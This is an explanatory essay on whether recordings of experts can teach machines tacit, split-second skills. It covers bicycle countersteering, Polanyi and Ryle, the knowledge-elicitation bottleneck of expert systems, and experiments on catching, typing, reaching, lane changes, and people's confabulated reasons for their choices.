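# Can Expert Demonstrations Teach Split-Second Tacit Skill?

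## Tacit skill, demonstration and the question in two parts

Tacit skill is skill that a person can exercise but cannot describe accurately enough for someone else to follow. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, and catching a ball is another. Since at least the 1980s, engineers have tried to give machines such skills by recording experts at work and having a program learn from the recordings. The result then depends less on the expert's explanation and much more on what the recordings contain.

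People can turn left on a bicycle without being able to describe correctly how they do it. Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle shop, asked dozens of riders and never found one who got all the facts right at first. Almost all said they turned the handlebars to the left. Åström, Klein and Lennartsson quote Wright's recollection in *Bicycle Dynamics and Control* (2005) and explain the mechanics. The rider first turns the handlebars slightly to the right. The wheels move right, out from under the rider, and the bicycle tips to the left. The handlebars then turn left, and the bicycle leans into the curve. Engineers call this countersteering, and on a motorcycle the initial push may last only an eighth of a second.

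Wright's story is an anecdote, but anyone can repeat the inquiry. The wrong answer usually does a cyclist no harm, but it can matter on a motorcycle. Åström and colleagues blame a significant number of accidents on novices who fail to countersteer. When a car appears from the right, for example, the novice turns the handlebars left to get away from it, which steers the motorcycle into the car.

### Knowing more than one can tell

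The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made cycling a standard example in the theory of knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observed that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an "entirely wrong" one, and still ride. His better-known line, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his later book *The Tacit Dimension* and is quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*.

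Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. A batsman watches the ball while relying on the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead. A rower feels the blade tearing the water, although the body senses only pressure on the palm and fingers. Polanyi called awareness of the ball and the blade "focal" and awareness of the bat and the pressure "subsidiary", meaning that people know the bat and the pressure only through what they help to accomplish. He held that nobody can attend wholly to such parts while relying on them, so a performer who tries to report them disturbs the performance.

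This claim is about the performer. Polanyi accepted that an observer could use motion studies, which break a movement down into its components, to identify muscular acts that the performer could never have named. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a pupil who has learned every component must still find the knack of coordinating them.

Seventeen years earlier, Ryle (1945) had drawn a related distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. He argued that knowing facts, however many, does not amount to having an ability. In his chess example, a strong player passes on every rule and maxim he can think of, and a weak player memorises them and can recite them on demand, yet still plays badly. Even if the weak player's mistake is failing to consider the right maxim at the right time, more maxims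 would not fix it, because choosing a maxim that fits the position and seeing how to apply it are also things a player can do well or badly. If doing them well required considering a further maxim, that maxim would need applying too, and no one would ever make a move.

Ryle wrote that it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to say why a skilled person tends to succeed. He and Polanyi therefore point to different obstacles. Polanyi's is that the expert cannot state the rule, and Ryle's is that knowing the rule does not amount to having the ability. Ryle's obstacle looks less serious for a machine than for a chess pupil, at least where the skill comes down to a formula over quantities the machine can measure, since a computer runs the formula without having to judge whether it applies. But someone still has to find the formula, so Polanyi's obstacle remains. Snowdon's *Knowing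 How and Knowing That: A Distinction Reconsidered* later questioned whether the two really are different types of knowledge. An engineer can leave that dispute open, because a cyclist who "knows" the facts of countersteering in some philosophical sense still cannot state them when asked.

### The interview problem

Polanyi's obstacle became a practical problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when companies and universities began to build expert systems. These programs store specialist knowledge as if-then rules, apply the rules to a case to give advice, and can show the user which rules led to it. To get the rules, "knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists such as physicians and chemists.

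The interviews went slowly. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, put the typical yield at a few rules per person per day, though a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. At three rules a day, a thousand rules would take well over a year of working days. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called this the bottleneck problem. He wrote in 1977 that experts keep much of their knowledge private because they are unable, rather than unwilling, to share it (quoted in Doyle, 1984, *Expert Systems Without Computers*). Interviewers also risked getting wrong rules. According to the review *First generation expert systems* (1988), builders tended to overvalue the ways experts claim to solve problems.

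Researchers disagreed about how serious the problem was. Feigenbaum believed that a second person could uncover the private knowledge by working painstakingly through many specific cases. Doyle was more optimistic. He recalled a 1980 workshop where two experts arrived with their expertise already documented, and the programming teams had prototypes running within a couple of days. He doubted that the two were unusual in anything except motivation. Donald Michie, who had spent years on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, disagreed. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reported from his laboratory's tests that experts become less able to describe a skill as it becomes more complex, and that the part they cannot describe begins "surprisingly soon".

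Both sides were arguing mostly about work that allows time to think. The case for interviewing is weaker when the work is fast. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, compares the pilot of a Boeing 747 with the pilot of a fighter. The 747 is so heavy that lowering the flaps takes several seconds to have an effect, so its pilot has to plan ahead consciously. The fighter responds to the controls so quickly that its pilot has no time for conscious thought. Sammut adds that even then, a skilled operator can usually name the goals and sub-goals, but cannot supply the procedure for achieving each one.

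### Michie's proposal

Michie noticed that experts train apprentices more by presenting examples in a sensible order than by reciting rules, and the apprentice works out the rest. He described the interview method as turning know-how into "say-how" and then into a program. He proposed using "show-how" instead, by collecting examples of the expert's decisions and having an induction program work out general rules from them, as an apprentice would. By the time he wrote, the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen was using machine-made rules instead of his own as his reference for diagnosing soybean diseases.

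Michie meant the idea to apply to quick physical skills as well as to slow work like diagnosing a plant. He wrote that someone contracted to build a robot bicyclist would have to choose what to measure and how often, and then monitor a human who can already ride. He guessed that a person samples the world no more than about ten times a second. Sammut later summed up the attitude by saying that where a person can do the task, "we ask to be shown how".

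The proposal's weakness is that the induction program can use only the measurements someone has chosen to record. Michie thought this a small difficulty, because an expert who cannot state the rules "has no trouble" knowing which low-level measurements are relevant, and at worst lists a few too many. That may be true for leaf spots, but it is a much less safe assumption for Polanyi's rower, who would list the angle of the oar and might never mention the pressure on his palm. An engineer who believed Wright's cyclists might record the position of the handlebars once a second and miss the push to the right.

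### Terms

The bicycle can serve to define the vocabulary of the field.

A **demonstration** is a recording of an expert doing the task, as a sequence of situations and the actions taken in them. For the robot bicyclist, it might be a log of the bicycle's lean, its speed and what the rider did with the handlebars, recorded ten times a second. It is written as a list of pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, where s is a situation and a is an action.

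A **policy** is the rule that turns what a machine observes into an action. Today it is usually a trained neural network, but it can be simple enough to write in a sentence, such as "If the bicycle leans right, steer right, and steer further the more it leans."

**Imitation learning** is a family of methods that use demonstrations to train a machine to act. In some of them, the expert also watches the machine ride and gives corrections.

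**Behavioural cloning** is the simplest form of imitation learning. The program looks for a policy π whose outputs π(s) are as close as possible to the recorded actions a, averaged over the log. For the bicycle, it fits a function that predicts the rider's handlebar movement from lean and speed, and the machine then makes the predicted movement. *Behavioural Cloning*, a page from UNSW, the Australian university where Sammut worked, describes the log as the subject's actions and the situation that prompted each. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) points out that a basic clone has no representation of a goal. It maps the present situation to an action, and it can fail entirely in a situation unlike any in the log.

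**Reinforcement learning** is training by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. A robot bicyclist might get one point for each second it stays upright, fall many times, and keep the adjustments that raised its score. It can learn this way without an expert, as long as its performance can be scored and its falls do no harm.

**Closed-loop control** adjusts each action to the observed results of earlier ones. A machine that played back a fixed list of handlebar angles would have no such loop and would fall at the first bump. Åström and colleagues give the closed-loop rule δ = −kφ for an idealised bicycle, where φ is the lean to the right, δ is the steering angle to the left, and k sets how strongly the rider responds. The minus sign means that the rider steers into the lean. The bicycle stays up only if k is greater than bg/V², where b is the distance between the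 wheel contacts, g is the acceleration of gravity and V is the speed. Millions of people satisfy this inequality every day without being able to state it. With b at one metre, a rider going 5 metres per second needs more than about 0.4 degrees of steering for each degree of lean. At half that speed the figure is about 1.6, so a slow bicycle needs far larger steering movements.

The loop also includes a **response delay**, the time between an event and the expert's action in response to it. Åström and colleagues cite a motorcycle study in which it was 0.1 seconds for pushing on the handlebars and 0.3 seconds for leaning the upper body. Each action in the log is therefore a response to a slightly earlier event, which the log does not identify.

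### Three kinds of verbal report

People can talk about a skill at different times and in answer to different questions, and the reports deserve different amounts of trust.

*Thinking aloud* means saying one's thoughts while doing a task. It suits a chess problem, but a cyclist cannot say "slightly right, now left" in the time the movement takes, and if Polanyi is right about attention, trying to say it would spoil the turn.

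*Recalling afterwards* means answering a question about a particular occasion, such as what a rider's hands did at the corner they just took. The answer can only be as accurate as the rider's memory, and a movement the rider never noticed may have left no memory.

*Justifying afterwards* means saying why one did something, or why it was right. A cyclist can do this from general beliefs about bicycles, and so can someone who has never ridden one. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence that the speaker had access to what produced the action.

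Recollections and justifications are both given after the fact, and they are easily confused in conversation. Wright asked riders how they turn in general, so most of them probably answered from a theory of steering rather than a memory of any one turn. Under further questioning, some agreed that they first moved the handlebars a little to the right. They may have remembered doing so, reasoned it out, or accepted what the questioner seemed to want, and their answer would be worded the same in each case.

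### The question in two parts

Whether expert demonstrations can teach tacit skill is two questions. The first is whether the expert can state the skill, which depends on what people can report. The second is whether the recording contains what the skill depends on, which is a matter of sensors, sampling rates and the choice of what to log. Michie and Camacho (1994) separate these questions at the start of *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, where they claim that real-time control skills are ordinarily tacit, but that programs can construct rules that reproduce them, given enough sampling of the expert's input and output. The result then depends on whether the log has captured that input.

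Quinlan gives a test for one way it can fail. If two records agree on every measurement but have different correct answers, no rule based on those measurements can be right about both, and he calls the measurements "inadequate". Suppose the log shows the same lean and speed at two moments, but the rider steers differently because a gust of wind hit his face at one of them. The gust is a **hidden input**, something the expert responded to that the recording leaves out. Statisticians call it an unobserved confounder. The test is less decisive for movement than for Quinlan's clear-cut categories. Riders are inconsistent, so a conflict between two records may be noise. Finely graded measurements also rarely match exactly, so a log can lack something important without showing a contradiction.

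The recorded action can also be incomplete. The front fork of an ordinary bicycle turns towards a lean by itself, and the rider adds to that turn. In the model of Åström and colleagues, the handlebar angle for a lean φ is −(k·k₁ + k₂)φ, where k is the rider's own response and k₁ and k₂ depend on the bicycle and its speed. A log of angles gives only the total in the brackets. A machine that can set the angle directly may balance well by copying that total. If the machine has to push on the handlebars, as a person does, the log is not enough to work out how hard it should push unless someone has measured the bicycle separately or recorded the force.

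The answers to the two questions can fall out in any combination, as these invented cases illustrate.

| | The recording contains what the skill depends on | The recording leaves something out |
|---|---|---|
| **The expert can state the skill** | An airline pilot lowers the flaps at set speeds; the log has airspeed and flap position | The same pilot waits because of a radio instruction; the log has no sound |
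| **The expert cannot state the skill** | A cyclist balances on a smooth, windless path; the log has lean, speed and the force on the handlebars | A rower adjusts to the pressure of the oar on the palm; the log is a video |

Michie was counting on cases like the cyclist on the smooth path. A machine can learn to balance even if the rider's account is entirely wrong, because it needs nothing from that account. In the case of the radio instruction, one question to the pilot is enough to fix the log, but an engineer who had given up on interviews would not ask it. The rower's case is hard because he cannot say what is missing and the video does not show it. Either someone has to guess that the handle needs a pressure sensor, or the machine has to learn the feel of the water through its own practice.

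## Experiments on what people can say about fast movements

Wilbur Wright could check his riders' accounts only against his own understanding of bicycles. Psychologists have since measured people's movements and compared the measurements with what those people said about them. They have done this with catching and reaching, and have run related tests on typists and drivers. Most of the questions were about what people did or saw, which should be easier to answer than why they made a choice. People still got a good deal wrong, though how much that proves depends on how the researchers asked.

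### The angle a catcher watches

Catching is a good skill to test because researchers largely agree on what guides it, at least when the ball comes straight towards the catcher. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, explain the geometry in terms of the angle of gaze, α, the angle above the horizontal at which the catcher has to look to see the ball.

Suppose someone throws the ball from the catcher's eye level, and ignore air resistance. The ball moves horizontally at speed v and takes T seconds to come back down to eye level. With g as the acceleration of gravity, its height above eye level at time t is ½gt(T − t). If the catcher is standing in the right place, the ball still has a horizontal distance of v(T − t) to go. The tangent of the angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance:

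tan α = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt / 2v

The flight time cancels, and what remains grows steadily with t. The angle itself therefore rises throughout the flight, but more and more slowly. For a throw at 45 degrees, the catcher is looking up at about 27 degrees when the ball reaches its highest point and at 45 degrees just before it arrives, so the gaze rises another 18 degrees while the ball is falling.

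If the ball will drop short by a distance d, the bottom of the fraction becomes v(T − t) + d, and the angle rises and then falls back to zero. If the ball will go too far, the angle rises faster and faster as the ball passes overhead. Air resistance changes the numbers but not these patterns.

A catcher can use the angle as an error signal. Someone running forwards speeds up if the angle starts to fall and slows down if it starts to rise faster. Someone running backwards does the reverse. The runner reaches the landing point at the same moment as the ball, without having to work out where that point is. Like steering a bicycle into a lean, this is closed-loop control with a simple rule. Reed and colleagues report that the rule accounts for 99% of the variance in their group's earlier measurements of people running to catch.

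### Asking the catchers

In their first experiment, Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who thought themselves above average at ball games to imagine a ball thrown from 20 metres away, and to say how they would know whether to stay put, run forwards or run back. Only one person, a physics graduate student who tried to derive the answer on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze. He got the use of the angle wrong, and said he had never thought of it before.

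Some of the others credited "experience" but could not say what it had taught them. The rest said they watched for the highest point of the flight, staying where they were if it came halfway between them and the thrower and running forwards if it came nearer the thrower. They cannot be doing this, because fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point. A catcher in line with the flight also cannot see when the ball gets there, since the catcher's gaze keeps rising smoothly. Even if the catcher could see it, the highest point would be a poor guide because air resistance makes the flight lopsided.

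People might know about the angle of gaze but not think to mention it, so in the second experiment the researchers explained it to 24 students, using a rising rocket and a descending parachutist as examples. The students imagined someone 8 metres away throwing a ball that landed short, arrived at knee height, in front of their eyes or high above their head, or flew over them. For each throw, they described how their gaze would move and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Judges gave each description a full mark, half a mark or nothing.

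The average score for the eye-level catch was 28%, compared with up to 98% for the other trajectories, yet the students were about equally confident in all their answers. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down. Those who played for the university or their region did no better than the rest. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because the reported agreement among the three judges was low (0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the marking is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

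Reed and colleagues suspect that the right answers came from the same mistaken theory as the wrong ones. People seem to picture the flight from the side and assume that their eyes go up and down with the ball. This is true when the ball lands short but false for the eye-level catch, and someone who ran so as to make it true would miss the ball. If every answer came from this theory, the 98% is no better evidence of self-knowledge than the 28%. That would also explain why confidence did not vary.

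### The objection of Shanks and St John

In 1994 the psychologists Shanks and St John reviewed experiments that seemed to show people using knowledge they could not report, and found none of them satisfactory. According to Reed and colleagues, Shanks and St John proposed two criteria for such experiments. The **information criterion** requires researchers to show that the information people fail to report is what controls their behaviour. The **sensitivity criterion** requires researchers to do everything reasonable to draw that information out, because people may be too unsure of it to volunteer it, or may have access to it only while doing the task.

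Shanks and St John also addressed the familiar example of grammar, which people use correctly without being able to state the rules. They argued that the rules might exist only as connection strengths in a neural network, which nobody could be expected to report. The same argument could apply to the rules Polanyi's cyclist follows without being able to state them.

The catching study does well on the information criterion because, whatever form the rule takes in the brain, people can ordinarily report their angle of gaze, since they know whether they are looking up or down. Catchers might still be using another quantity that merely correlates with the angle. Reed and colleagues answer that theirs is the only theory available for balls that come straight at the catcher, and that any substitute would have to track the angle so closely that someone conscious of it could work out how the angle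 was changing. This last inference is less convincing, because a catcher might be well aware of how a ball looks when it is coming right at him and still be unable to describe it in terms of angles.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to meet the sensitivity criterion. Nine students chose from seven descriptions, such as "up and then down" and "up at a decreasing rate", instead of finding their own words. They first chose from imagination. Then they tried to catch 20 balls while concentrating on how their gaze moved, and chose a description after each one. A video camera at the side recorded the ball and their eyes, so the researchers could calculate the true angle every 40 milliseconds.

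The average score for the eye-level catch was 0.44 when people answered from imagination and 0.53 when they answered just after catching. Neither that improvement nor the increase from 0.28 in the second experiment to 0.44 was statistically significant, but with nine people, only a large improvement would have been. Comparing 0.28 directly with 0.53 gives p = .051, just above the usual .05 threshold, though the comparison mixes different people and different ways of asking. Better questions may well get better answers, and Reed and colleagues concede that the emphasis on sensitivity was "vindicated to some extent".

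The individual answers are more informative than the averages. On the trial where each person caught the ball closest to eye level, one of the nine chose the correct description, about as many as would be expected by chance. Six said that their gaze went up and then stayed constant, which is nearly right, because the rise does slow down. The other two said that it dropped dramatically at the last moment, although the film showed it rising. Lack of confidence might lead someone to say nothing, but it does not explain why these two chose the opposite of what happened.

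Even those two answers are open to some doubt. A ball that arrives slightly below the eyes makes the gaze drop at the very end, and the published traces stop 40 milliseconds before the catch, so they cannot show a drop after that point. Reed and colleagues think a reflex blink would hide any such drop. They may be right, but meeting the sensitivity criterion would require repeating this experiment with many more catchers.

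Before catching, the more skilled players in the third experiment were more confident than the others (7.7 out of 10, against 5.4 for non-players) but no more accurate. This finding would worry anyone who interviews experts, but it needs the same caution, because the statistical test treats the 45 ratings as independent when they came from nine people, two of whom were skilled.

Someone building a catching machine doesn't need to resolve the uncertainty over what catchers know deep down. Interviews like those in the first experiment would have led the engineer to detect the highest point of the flight, while an ordinary video camera recorded what was needed to calculate the angle. Reed and colleagues also describe a neural network that McLeod and Maass built in 2003, with the changing angle of gaze as its input and acceleration forwards or backwards as its output. McLeod and Maass bred each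 generation from the versions that got closest to the ball. After about 50 rounds, the network was running so that the angle rose at a falling rate, as people do. It had been given neither the rule nor an expert to copy, but its designers had chosen the right input, which the catchers would have got wrong.

### Typists and the keyboard

Typing seems to be an even clearer case. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, tested skilled typists with free recall, cued recall and recognition, and found their knowledge of key locations incomplete and inaccurate. On average, the typists typed 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy but could correctly label only 15 letters on a blank keyboard, according to Futility Closet's *Words Without Language* (2019).

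Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) reports that novice typists do not appear to learn the key locations in the first place. If so, experts did not once know the layout and then forget it as typing became automatic, so interviewing them earlier in training would not help.

The typing study is weaker than the catching study on the information criterion. Typists may rely on a set of movements, one for each letter, rather than a map of the keyboard. If so, the blank-keyboard test requires information that they don't use when typing.

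In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), Liu, Crump and Logan asked typists to judge the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. Those who typed the pair of letters first made smaller errors and answered faster than those who only imagined the keyboard. Typing the letters gave them information they could use, so an interviewer who questions an expert away from the equipment may learn less than the expert could tell.

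### Hands that correct before the person notices

Some movements are over too soon for this kind of help. *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness* (Castiello, 1991) describes an experiment in which people reached to grasp an object that suddenly changed position as their hand began to move. They had to correct the movement and call out "Tah!" when they became aware of the change. The correction began 107 milliseconds into the movement, when the hand's acceleration peaked, earlier than the usual 120 milliseconds. People called out 420 milliseconds after the object moved, more than 300 milliseconds after the correction began.

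Doing two things at once did not cause the lag. People corrected their reach just as early when they did not have to call out, and they called out just as late when they did not have to reach. But producing a syllable takes time, so people presumably noticed the change somewhat before anyone heard them. The gap between correcting and noticing must therefore be shorter than the 300 milliseconds measured between correcting and reporting.

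In other experiments, people never noticed the change at all. *How do we know what we are doing?* (Sarrazin, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2007) reviews several of them. In 1986, Pélisson and colleagues moved a target while people's eyes were moving rapidly towards it, so they could not consciously detect the jump, but their hands still went to the new position. Most corrections of this kind begin within 100 to 150 milliseconds. A baseball batter sees a pitch for only about 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, according to *Differences in predictive and prospective control strategies by batting skill level* (Sun and Jang, 2025). If a batter were as slow to speak as the people in Castiello's experiment, the ball would be at or near the plate by the time the batter remarked on a change in its path.

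The performer could still try to recall the movement afterwards. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, tested how well people can do this. People drew lines straight ahead with a stylus while a mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted the visible line by 2 to 10 degrees, and people steered the hand the other way to keep the line looking straight. When asked after each trial where their hand had gone, they grossly underestimated how far it had veered from straight ahead. Nine of the 13 participants even misjudged the direction. They also did poorly when they answered by drawing the movement with their eyes closed, so their errors did not come from difficulty putting the movement into words.

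People's expectations also affect what they remember. In the study by Sarrazin and colleagues, seven volunteers pointed at a light that jumped to the right on half the trials, then retraced the path their finger had just taken. Beforehand, they said how likely they thought a jump was. When the light did jump, those who had strongly expected it tended to exaggerate the bend in their path, and those who had not tended to flatten it. The retracing began half a second after the movement ended, sooner than any interviewer could ask a question. After a six-second wait, the retraced paths were flatter. Seven people is a small sample, but the result fits older work cited in the study, in which people who had tried to move away from a jumping target remembered a faster and stronger response than they had made.

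More recent experiments suggest that people can partly monitor their own movements. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) had 31 people guide a cursor to a target with a joystick while a computer bent the cursor's path on most trials, by about 20 degrees on average. Participants noticed roughly two-thirds of the deviations. When they said they had noticed nothing, they were less sure of that answer the further the cursor had strayed. The published version, *Preserved Metacognition for Undetected Visuomotor Deviations* (2023), concludes that people can monitor a deviation "even when they deny perceiving it". *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence* (2025) similarly found that people became less confident in judging their own reach when the visual feedback did not match its direction.

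These people had a sense of how well the movement had gone, which is much less than being able to describe what the hand did. The joystick movements also lasted two seconds, and the cursor was visible. Still, an expert's sense that a movement went wrong may deserve more trust than the expert's explanation of what went wrong.

### Changing lanes without seeing the road

Drivers cannot even act out a lane change when the usual sensations are missing. To move into the left lane, a driver turns the wheel to the left and then about as far to the right of centre, before straightening it. At a steady speed V, the wheel angle δ roughly sets how fast the car's heading changes. If ψ is the heading relative to the road, the car moves sideways at about Vψ. The car ends up parallel to the road only if ψ returns to zero, so on a straight road the left and right turns have to cancel out over the whole manoeuvre,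 and a driver who leaves out the second turn goes off the road.

In 2002, Guy Wallis and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator left out the second turn of a lane change when they could not see the road. Xu (2016), in *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control*, reviews this work and adds further experiments from Wallis's laboratory. Earlier research had suggested that drivers depend less on sight. In Godthelp's *Precognitive control* (1985), drivers lost sight of the road for one second during the first turn of the wheel and still changed lanes about as well as with a full view, but they could see the road again before they finished the manoeuvre. Godthelp's drivers may have been learning from this, since Wallis and colleagues found that drivers could learn to change lanes in darkness after several attempts if they were shown where they had ended up after each one.

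In 2007 the same group found that drivers could change lanes normally with glimpses of a tenth of a second, as long as each glimpse came at the start of a turn of the wheel. Drivers can also take a corner, which needs only one turn of the wheel, without seeing it. So each movement is well practised and drivers can make it without seeing, but they need some sensation to start the next one.

Cloete and Wallis (2009) tested drivers on a swerve around an obstacle and back, which requires three turns of the wheel. Without vision, drivers made only two. Cloete and Wallis infer that people misunderstand what a steering wheel does. People seem to think that the car slides sideways for as long as they hold the wheel to one side, so that one turn would be enough to change lanes. The drivers' error is therefore systematic, like that of Wright's cyclists, and fits a simple theory that everyday driving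 contradicts.

Xu found the same omission on a circular road, where the driver has to keep the wheel turned all the time, so the omission has little to do with the way a wheel centres itself. It also persisted when drivers could see a field of moving dots or texture. Xu and Wallis (2018) report in *When flow is not enough* that drivers could judge their heading from this pattern of motion, called optic flow, but did not use it to straighten up.

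Xu then tested drivers in a real car at about 45 kilometres an hour, using shutter glasses to block their view during the lane change. Xu measured the return ratio, (H_peak − H_final) / H_peak, where H_peak is the largest change of heading and H_final is the heading at the end. A driver who straightens the car completely scores 1, and one who never turns back scores 0.

| 17 drivers, without vision | Average return ratio |
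|---|---|
| Simulator, before the real car | 0.16 |
| Real car | 1.06 |
| Simulator, after the real car | 0.31 |

At 0.16, a driver who had turned 10 degrees towards the new lane would still be pointing more than 8 degrees off course at the end, enough to cross another 3.5-metre lane every two seconds. In the real car, the same people straightened the car without seeing anything, but most of the error returned when they went back to the simulator.

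Xu had picked these drivers because they failed in the simulator. Another ten of the 41 people tested there did reasonably well without vision and took no further part, so the error is common but not universal. People chosen for low scores are likely to improve somewhat by chance when tested again, which might explain part of the rise to 0.31 but could not explain 1.06. The drivers were erratic in the real car, though, sometimes straightening too much and sometimes too little, and their ratios varied more than twice as much from trial to trial as they did with vision.

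The most likely explanation is that the drivers used the car's movement to judge when to turn back. A lane change pushes the driver to one side and then the other, and in these tests the push peaked at about a fifth of the force of gravity. The balance organs in the inner ear detect this push, and so does the skin where the seat and seatbelt press. Drivers in an earlier simulator, whose moving platform tilted and turned them but did not carry them sideways, still left out the second turn. Xu could not separate the inner ear's contribution from that of the seat's pressure.

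These drivers have a skill that they cannot describe and cannot perform in a simulator with no view. They can use it only while the car keeps responding to their movements. An interview would miss this skill, and asking experts at a desk to supply the steering for recorded scenes might miss it too, because nothing they do there moves the car.

The steering-wheel log from an ordinary lane change contains both turns, whatever the driver believes, but the recording may lack the sideways push that prompted the second one. A camera does not register that push, and an engineer who relied on the driver's account would have no reason to fit an accelerometer. The machine may manage without sensing the push if it can measure its heading relative to the lane and use that to decide when to turn back. The recording therefore has to contain either the push or something else that can do the same job.

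## Experiments on reasons given after a decision

Researchers mostly asked the catchers and drivers what they had done or seen. Someone trying to get rules out of an expert also asks why the expert chose a particular club or braked at one point and not sooner. People usually answer such questions fluently, even though they describe their own hand movements badly. Psychological research suggests that many of these answers are sincere guesses. People's reports are more accurate when they only have to say what is on their mind during the task.

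### Guessing at one's own reasons

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people could not find one of the solutions, which was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Once someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one of the cords moving. The person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When Maier asked where the idea had come from, people said things like "It just dawned on me," and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

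*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) used this experiment in a general case against trusting the reasons people give. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of Maier's participants mentioned the moving cord, and even they may not have remembered its effect. Another of Maier's hints, twirling a weight on a cord, helped no one. When he showed it to some people before the useful hint, all of them credited the twirled weight and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

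Nisbett and Wilson argue that a person who has just acted knows the situation and what they did, but has no record of how one led to the other. In their account, when asked why, the person uses general beliefs about what makes people do things to find a likely cause, and sincerely reports it. The answer will be right if the real cause is obvious and plausible, but a stranger's guess would have been right too.

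Researchers can test the theory by comparing people's reports of what influenced them with outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. For some students they cut a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who read the shortened version and saw the description only afterwards predicted very nearly the same effect. Reading the description in context apparently gave people no special knowledge of how it had affected them. Anyone who writes reasons for a recording of someone else's driving is, at first, an outsider in the same sense.

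Participants' reports also matched outsiders' guesses in experiments by Latané and Darley, which showed that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when there are other witnesses. Participants insisted that the other witnesses had not influenced them, and people who only heard the experiments described thought the same.

Some of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is weaker for individuals than for groups. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the rate of intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. But if the cues only doubled the rate, about half of the students who gave the intended answer would have given it anyway. The reasons those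 students gave may have been the real ones, and nobody can tell which students they were.

In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. They also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They do not claim that people could never be accurate. A person might do better if a researcher alerted them beforehand and interrupted them in the middle of a decision than if they answered a minute later.

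### Reasons for choices people did not make

To show that a particular person's reason is false, a researcher has to know what that person really chose. The Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found a way to do this with a card trick. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which people cited constantly but which had not led to a programme of experiments.

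In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Some people had two seconds to look, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the person had just rejected. The person picked it up and explained the choice.

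Johansson and colleagues left out two people who had seen through the trick and analysed the remaining 354 swaps. People noticed 13% of them at the time. The total came to no more than 26% even after a long interview in which people could sort through the photographs and pick out any that might have been switched. The swaps were no harder to spot when the two faces were more alike. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice a swap if someone tried it on them.

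Some of the explanations cannot have been true, because people praised features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted their original choice, such as the woman's smile, even though the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Some memory of the original choice had therefore survived. Independent raters compared explanations of swapped and ordinary choices and found no difference in detail, emotion or certainty.

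Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people make up their reasons for ordinary choices too. Their result is consistent with this but does not establish it. People might usually remember their real reason and make up a plausible one when memory fails, and the two could sound identical. Either way, an interviewer cannot treat a confident, detailed answer as a sign that the expert is remembering.

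The low detection rate also depends on how the researchers asked. Johansson and colleagues accept that a direct question after every choice would probably have caught more swaps, which is the concern behind Shanks and St John's sensitivity criterion. They wanted to imitate normal conversation, in which people have no cause for suspicion, and most interviews with experts proceed the same way.

Choosing between two strangers' faces is a minor decision, and experts might keep better track of decisions in their own field. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* offers a little evidence for this, reporting that financial sophistication helped to predict who would detect a swap. Among the responses from people who missed a swap, 62% still kept to the original preference and 20% implied a significant change, so people who missed one usually had not lost track of what they had wanted.

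### What golfers remember of a putt

In 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novice and expert golfers to describe in writing the last putt they had taken. The experts mentioned about two fewer mechanical steps, such as positioning the hands or swinging the putter, than the novices did. Beilock and Carr concluded that practice turns the stroke into a procedure that runs without step-by-step attention, so experts remember little of it.

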